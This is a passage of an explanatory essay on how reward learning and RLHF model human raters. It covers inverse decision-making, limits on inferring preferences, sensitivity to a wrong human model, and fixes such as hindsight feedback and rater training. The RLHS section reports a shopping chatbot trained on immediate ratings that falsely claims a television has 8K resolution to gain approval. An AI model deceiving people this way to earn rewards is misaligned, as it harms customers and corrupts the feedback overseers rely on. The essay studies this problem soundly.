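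Rothkopf's group has since studied the shape of these costs further. Niehues, Straub and Rothkopf (2025), in *Revisiting Cost Functions in Sensorimotor Decision-Making*, point out that researchers usually choose quadratic costs because they make the mathematics easier, with no guarantee that they describe people. The main finding of a later conference poster by the same three researchers is its title, *People's cost functions in sensorimotor decision-making reveal complex effort costs* (2026). If effort costs are complex, a model with a simple effort term may attribute some of their effect to beliefs.

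Straub and colleagues accept that people are not always optimal for the task they are given. They describe their methods as inferring "under which assumptions the behavior would have been optimal". Some set of assumptions would probably make almost any behaviour optimal, so a good fit to one task is weak evidence for the inferred assumptions. A better test is whether the values inferred in one task predict what the same person does in another.

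### What a person knows, and what they expect of the future

The same question arises in a larger setting when people take detours on foot. Schultheis, Schönfeld and colleagues, including Rothkopf, infer from a person's route which parts of an environment that person knows about (*What do you know?*, 2025). They assume the person is trying to reach a goal, knows only part of the map and revises the plan after learning more.

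The model treats the walker as a shortest-path planner who treats uncertain connections optimistically but adds a penalty for the uncertainty, so an unknown passage has to shorten the route enough to be worth trying. The method samples possibilities for what the walker might know and gives more weight to those under which the observed route makes sense. Algorithms that update shortest paths when the map changes keep the computation manageable. The researchers tested the method on simulated routes and on routes that people took in an online experiment, and report that the model captures how people navigate under uncertainty.

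An example with invented numbers shows how much the inference depends on the assumed goal. A woman takes the main road, a ten-minute trip, when an alley would have taken six minutes. An observer initially gives her a 50% chance of knowing the alley. If people who know it use it 95% of the time and people who don't know it find it by chance 10% of the time, seeing her on the main road lowers that chance to about 5%. But if 30% of people avoid alleys whatever they know, the chance is about 26%, because a dislike of alleys could also explain her choice.

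A person's beliefs about risk can also look like impatience. Many people would take €100 now over €150 in a month, yet prefer €150 in 13 months to €100 in 12. A fixed monthly discount rate cannot produce both choices, so a learner that assumed one would have to treat one of the choices as a mistake. Hyperbolic discounting can produce both, since it lowers the value of a reward steeply at first and more gently later. Schultheis explains the pattern by uncertainty about risk. If a promised reward might fall through at a constant but unknown rate, and the person's belief about that rate is an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 per month, the average chance that the reward survives t months is 1/(1 + t). The €150 is then worth €75 when it is a month away, less than €100 now, but at 13 months it is worth about €10.70, against €7.70 for the €100 at 12. A promise that has survived a year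 is probably safe, so the extra month adds little risk. In *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022), Schultheis, Rothkopf and Heinz Koeppl developed methods for finding optimal behaviour under such discount functions and for learning the function from someone's decisions.

### Why simplicity doesn't single out the true goal

All these methods specify how people turn goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could learn without specifying this. They call the link from goals to actions a planner. It takes in a reward function and returns a policy, which describes what the person does in every situation. The planner contains all of the person's skill, bias and irrationality. The observer sees only the policy and must infer both the planner and the reward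 function from it.

Their argument runs as follows.

1. Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour. For each reward there is a planner that ignores it and produces the observed policy anyway.
2. More observation doesn't help, because the argument already grants the observer perfect knowledge of the policy and of the environment.
3. The possible loss is large. Whatever a machine does in its ignorance, some compatible reward function makes its loss at least half of the worst possible loss.
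4. A preference for simple explanations, measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them, doesn't remove the absurd ones. A program for any complete explanation also yields the policy, and a few extra lines turn the policy into an absurd explanation.
5. The explanation that people would find reasonable is probably longer, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large each one is.
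6. The observer therefore needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as approximately rational, which observation alone cannot supply.

A rater who always picks the longer of two answers illustrates the fourth step. The rater might want length and choose it, hate length and reliably choose what they hate, or want nothing and choose by reflex. All three accounts are short and fit every choice. Most people would favour a different account, in which the rater wants accurate answers and takes length as a sign of care. That account is longer because it must also specify how accuracy and length are related and how far the rater trusts the sign.

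The rater's behaviour also fits the reverse of the reasonable account, in which the rater wants inaccurate answers and makes exactly the opposite mistakes in pursuing them. Reversing both the reward and the planner takes hardly any extra code, so choosing the simpler account cannot separate a person's goals from their negation.

Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the proof of the first step is trivial. The fourth step depends on a "reasonable" programming language, since a contrived one could make any chosen explanation short. They present the fifth as a conjecture and support it with qualitative evidence. For example, irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine, and a full account of human bias would have to include that difference. People from different cultures also disagree about what is rational, and even one person's view varies between occasions.

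In one of their examples, Alice holds a strong poker hand against Bob, who is betting confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and believe from the cards that she will win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and believe from his confidence that he has the better hand. These opposite goals, paired with different beliefs, lead to the same call. Seeing what she does when she already knows Bob's cards would distinguish the two goals in practice, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that interpreting her behaviour this way already requires a great many normative assumptions.

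### What measuring noise and varying the task can settle

The work of Rothkopf's group suggests a reply to Armstrong and Mindermann: researchers can measure a person's noise in a separate test, then change the task until the remaining explanations predict different behaviour. I infer this reply from the papers, which do not address Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. It works on the cases above. Dim light separates Ada from Ben, a ball over the head separates a planner from a rule-follower, and a view of Bob's cards would separate Alice's two motives.

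It doesn't refute the general argument, because a policy already includes what the person does in dim light. Someone could want the opposite of what Ada wants and always pick the action that is worst by their own standard. This person would aim at 95 cm in bright light and 92 cm in dim light, exactly as Ada does, and would match her in any further experiment. Measuring noise separately doesn't solve the problem either. A vision test measures how well people see only if they are trying to answer correctly, and counting the planted errors a rater reports shows how many they notice only if they report the ones they see.

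The assumption that people pursue their goals reasonably well given their limits excludes the perverse version of Ada. It is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, but a mild one that few people would contest. They hope that a few minimal assumptions and enough data will be sufficient. Bounded rationality could be one of those assumptions, and the experiments could supply the data. However, they warn that explaining biases as the best use of limited computation seems extremely difficult in practice. They also object that such explanations, when they appeal to the environments in which people evolved, equate human goals with evolution's. The second objection is weaker against Rothkopf's approach, which estimates each person's costs from that person's behaviour.

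Deciding what belongs in the goal is harder. The models' cost function penalises both effort and missing the target. For a person sliding a puck, that seems right, since a helpful machine should spare them effort. But a tired rater may pick the first acceptable answer because reading the second one is work. A model could fit the rater's clicks perfectly and show that the rater wants accuracy and dislikes reading, but the developer would still have to decide whether a good answer is one that spares the rater the reading, and collecting more clicks wouldn't settle that.

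Changing the task also requires the person to keep thinking in the same way, and evidence from Rothkopf's own group suggests that people don't always do so. In her doctoral thesis, *Cognitive Strategies and Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (2026), Inga Ibs studied people who had to work out a reward from demonstrations. Their decisions and eye movements showed that they shifted between inference based on a model of the situation and more approximate or biased strategies, depending on how complex the environment was and how much information they had. An experimenter who makes a task harder in order to separate beliefs from costs may therefore also change how the person plans. Ibs proposes extending the models to cover these shifts, but they would then have more unknowns to estimate from the same behaviour.

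## What a wrong model of the human does to the learned reward

Researchers had criticised the usual human models before 2024. In *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, Lindner and El-Assady (2022) argued that reinforcement learning needs human models that are personal, contextual and dynamic. A novice can't judge everything an expert can, a doctor may check an AI system's advice more carefully than someone using a phone assistant, and a rater's knowledge and energy change over a session. Like the workshop organisers after them, they complained that the assumptions in the usual models had gone unchallenged. They explained that researchers keep the simple models because these make learning tractable, and they expected realistic ones to make it harder.

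Casper and colleagues listed the open problems of RLHF in 2023. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) singles out two of them: people make simple mistakes when they lack time, attention or care, and an AI system can mislead them into approving bad answers.

The closest parallel to Rothkopf's position within cognitive science is a review for engineers by Ho and Griffiths (2021), *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*. They want a human model to be accurate and to carry over to new situations. The theory that people maximise expected utility carries over easily but is false. The catalogue of heuristics and biases is more accurate, but an engineer can't use it to predict which shortcut people will take in a new setting. Ho and Griffiths see promise in resource rationality, a form of bounded rationality that stresses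 the time and effort that computation takes, whereas Rothkopf's models place more of the limits in perception and movement. Ho and Griffiths report that engineers keep asking them for an up-to-date model of human behaviour to plug into their systems, and that they have to answer that none exists.

A developer who follows this advice will therefore be working with a model that is better than the Boltzmann rule but still wrong.

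### When a small error stays small

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked how accurate the human model must be for the inferred reward to be accurate. They first showed that a small worst-case bias in the model can cause an enormous error in the reward. Suppose a model predicts that drivers slow down at a certain junction 51% of the time if they care about cyclists and 49% of the time if they don't. A caring driver who, out of habit, slows down only 49% of the time will look exactly like an uncaring one, however long the observer watches.

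They also found a condition that limits the damage. If the data are informative enough about the reward, the error in the reward grows at most linearly with the error in the human model. A simple version of such a bound is

‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · D

θ* are the person's true reward parameters, and θ̂ are the fitted ones. D is the divergence between what the person does and what the model predicts for someone with that true reward. The constant c measures how sharply the fit worsens as the parameters move away from the best estimate. If c is above zero, a condition called strong log-concavity, halving D halves the largest possible squared error.

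When c is close to zero, the bound allows almost any error. In the comparison formula with β = 1, c depends on how lopsided the choices are. If A's win rate moves from 50% to 50.9%, the fitted reward gap changes by about 0.04. If it moves from 99% to 99.9%, the gap changes by 2.3. The same pattern appears with the rater who misses errors. Lowering the assumed noticing rate from the true 30% to 29% raises the fitted value of correctness from 2 to 2.08, but lowering it from 20% to 19% raises the value from 4.2 to 7.6.

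Hong et al.'s theory leaves open which errors matter most in practice. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) compared several kinds of irrationality in simulated decision problems, including a driving task. Assuming the Boltzmann model when the simulated person had some other bias severely harmed the inference. But a learner that assumed the right type of bias with the wrong parameters often did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann choice. For example, a robot that correctly assumed the person was short-sighted still gained a lot when it was wrong about the form of short-sightedness. This favors Rothkopf's approach, since cognitive scientists are more likely to know what kind of limit a person has than its exact size.

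### Errors that no guarantee covers

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They object that Hong, Bhatia and Dragan assume a single best-fitting reward, which most real problems lack, and that nobody has established when strong log-concavity holds. They also object to measuring error by the distance between parameters, because doubling every reward changes the parameters a lot without changing what a machine should do. Their measure compares how two rewards rank all possible policies. It is 0 when the rankings agree, and they consider 0.5 very large.

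By this measure, inverse reinforcement learning with the Boltzmann model tolerates any error in the randomness parameter β, as they had proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), but almost no other error in the model. For any human model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, tiny changes in behaviour can nearly reverse the inferred ranking. For example, someone with a reward gap of 0.01 in favour of A picks A 50.25% of the time, while someone with the same gap in favour of B picks A 49.75% of the time. A difference of half a percentage point can therefore reverse the inferred preference, and a machine that maximises the fitted reward would then pursue the wrong option every time.

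The learner also needs the exact rate at which the person discounts future rewards. With any mistake in that rate, however small, it can't guarantee an error below 0.5. Suppose entering a room earns a reward of 990 and leaving it one step later brings a penalty of 1,000. Someone who values the next step's rewards at 99% of immediate ones is indifferent to the room, because 0.99 × 1,000 is 990. An observer who assumes 98% would explain the same indifference by an entry reward of 980. A machine that maximises this inferred reward at the correct rate of 99% will avoid the room, because it calculates a loss of 10 from entering. If the rewards and penalties are a thousand times larger, the calculated loss is 10,000, although the mistake in the rate is no bigger.

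A similar theorem covers mistakes about how actions change the world. It applies to people who plan with false beliefs, such as the two participants in the tracking study who seemed to expect the blob to drift. A richer human model can estimate such beliefs instead of assuming they are true. The estimate will be closer but not exact, and the theorems do not guarantee that a closer estimate leads to a more accurate learned reward.

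These are worst-case results about sequences of actions, and comparing two single answers involves no discount rate. Few people have preferences with huge rewards and penalties that almost cancel. Skalse and Abate accept that a learner might avoid some of the bad cases by considering only a restricted set of rewards that includes the true one. They recommend checking learned rewards carefully, combining behaviour with other data, and designing algorithms on the assumption that the human model is wrong.

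### Learning the human model from data

If hand-built models are always somewhat wrong, developers might instead train a neural network to predict what people choose. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that people's goals and biases can't both be recovered from behaviour alone, but researchers can offer people gambles for money and set the payoffs themselves.

Ho and Griffiths describe how machine learning overtook psychological models at predicting people's choices between gambles as the data grew. In a 2015 competition, entrants had 90 pairs of gambles to learn from, and psychological models mostly beat off-the-shelf machine learning. In a later competition with 210 pairs, fairly generic machine learning came out ahead. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues then collected choices on more than 10,000 pairs for *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*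 (2021). An unconstrained network trained on all of them outperformed every existing psychological theory.

Rothkopf was senior author of a reanalysis of these data, *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* (Thomas, Straub and colleagues, 2024). It compared the large dataset, from 14,711 workers on the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk, with the 2015 competition's data from students at two Israeli universities. Networks trained on one group predicted the other group's choices poorly.

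The groups differed most clearly when one gamble stochastically dominated the other, meaning that it offered at least as good a chance of winning any given amount or more, and a better chance for some amounts. For 95% of such pairs, students chose the better gamble 84% to 100% of the time. The corresponding range for the online workers was 62% to 97%.

Thomas and colleagues suspected that the online choices were noisier. They took the network trained on the students and added two parameters, one for the share of people who guess and one that pulls everyone else's choices towards 50%:

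P_online = 0.276 × 0.5 + 0.724 × σ(0.624 × ln(P_lab / (1 − P_lab)))

The function σ turns log-odds back into a probability. The adjustment converts a 95% chance of choosing a gamble among the students into about 76% online. Adjusting the network with these two parameters reduced its typical error on the online data from about 16 percentage points to 12, which closed more than half of the gap to networks trained on the online choices. The same adjustment made its predictions for the students worse.

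Guessing on this scale wouldn't reverse a preference between two answers, but it would shrink the reward gaps a model learns, especially the large ones. If 27.6% of raters guess, no answer can win more than about 86% of its comparisons. With the standard formula, a true reward gap of 2 then appears as 1.2, and a gap of 10 appears as only 1.8. The reward model would score a dangerous error only slightly lower than a minor slip.

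In TU Darmstadt's press release *Dataset bias in machine learned theories of economic decisions* (2024), Rothkopf cautioned that success on one dataset doesn't guarantee success on others. His group's solution combined a trained network with a hypothesis from psychology, so the study supports using both. The case for learned models has also grown stronger since then. In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (2025), Zhu, Peterson and colleagues trained a network on over 90,000 decisions in two-player games, and it predicted people's choices better than the leading theories did.

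### Asking for feedback after the outcome

Another group of researchers, including Griffiths, changed when people give feedback instead of changing the human model. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) observe that a rater who judges advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and that the AI system can influence this prediction. A shopping chatbot that falsely says a television has 8K resolution gets a good rating from a customer who hasn't bought it yet.

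In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, the customer makes a decision, a language model then simulates the outcome, and the evaluator rates the chatbot after seeing that outcome. The chatbot can raise the customer's hopes, but this doesn't change whether the television has 8K resolution. Even an inaccurate simulation removes the incentive to deceive, as long as its errors don't depend on what the chatbot said.

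Language models played the customers and evaluators during training. Liang and colleagues then had 200 people each shop with one of two chatbots based on Llama-3-8B, each trained on one of the two kinds of feedback. Utility was −1 for buying a product that didn't meet the customer's requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

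| Average result | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from buyers returning the product | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows how little can be learned from the immediate ratings, because customers liked both chatbots about equally until they learned what they had bought. Refining β would not have helped much, since the ratings hardly differed. But the outcome is easy to simulate, because a product either meets a stated requirement or doesn't. Liang and colleagues concede that outcomes with many stages would need more elaborate simulation.

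### Giving suspect choices less weight

Horter and colleagues keep the Boltzmann formula but give every comparison its own β. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the rater's choice. The method then sets

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − D)))

where t is the threshold at which distrust sets in and k controls how abruptly it does. With k = 10 and t = 0.5, a choice with D = 0.1 gets a β of 0.98, and one with D = 0.9 gets 0.02. At Rothkopf's 2024 workshop, Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan had already presented a method that adjusts β to the difficulty of the comparison. Horter and colleagues look at the chosen answer as well, so a rater who avoids a trap keeps full weight.

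They tested this on questions designed to trigger biases, such as the tendency to cling to a first number or diagnosis. They simulated the raters' choices, with three for the biased answer to every one for the correct answer. On the larger dataset, which covers 29 biases, the language model Mistral-7B gave the correct answer 42.4% of the time before training. Training with β fixed at 1 lowered this to 1.8%, and other fixed or random values did about as badly. Training with the adjusted β raised it from 42.4% to 67.6%. On a smaller dataset, the method reached 49.2%, compared with 9% to 10% for the baselines, but the test set had only 21 questions.

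When a question has three biased choices for every correct one, the fitted reward favours the correct answer only if β is more than three times as high for the correct choices as for the biased ones. The fixed values of β could not meet this condition. If every rater has the same bias, even the adjusted β can't help, because the method can give a misleading choice less weight but can't infer what the rater would have chosen without the bias. A model of the bias itself, of the kind Rothkopf's group builds, could in principle infer this.

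The method also depends on how well the judge detects biases. Compared with fixed β, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge detected more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four it detected less than 55% of the time. A judge this good at detecting most biases could perhaps have labelled the answers without raters, and the baselines don't show how much the human choices added. Horter and colleagues also acknowledge that letting a language model discount what people explicitly chose risks paternalism.

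### Training people to fit the model

Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, agrees that the formula in RLHF is in effect a psychological model. In his 2025 talk *Building RLHF around psychological models of human preference*, he proposed that designers could also help people conform to the model the designers have chosen.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with people who compared short drives by a delivery vehicle on a grid. The vehicle lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin, and gained 50 for reaching the goal. A rater might prefer the drive that collected more points so far, as is usually assumed, or the one that showed better decisions. A drive that detours for a coin can have more points so far but show worse decisions.

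Showing people each drive's score under one of the two standards brought their choices significantly closer to that standard. This is only a proof of concept, because a developer who could compute the score would already know the reward. Training people to apply a standard also worked for both standards, with ten people in each condition. Only the training in the points standard carried over to a new game, and the researchers suspect that the harder standard had tired people out.

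The simplest intervention was to reword the question. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" shifted choices significantly towards the points standard, but asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect. Following the standard more closely didn't always produce a better learned reward. People trained on the standard followed it closely, but the rewards learned from their choices performed comparatively poorly.

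These interventions change how people turn what they want into an answer. They don't help a rater notice a hidden error, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they leave irrationality and uncertainty aside. The two standards are also the same for most current language model training, which compares single responses rather than sequences of decisions.

Rothkopf's papers favour describing people more accurately, Skalse and Abate want methods that work even when the description is inaccurate, and Liang and Knox prefer to change the conditions under which people answer. These groups overlap. Scott Niekum, who organised the 2024 workshop with Rothkopf, co-wrote an earlier version of the paper on making people conform, and Serena Booth co-wrote both that paper and the one on adjusting β. None of the experiments compares a detailed cognitive model of the rater with hindsight feedback or rater training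 on the same task. Rothkopf does not appear to have published a reply to these critics, so it is unknown whether he sees their proposals as alternatives or additions to his own approach.
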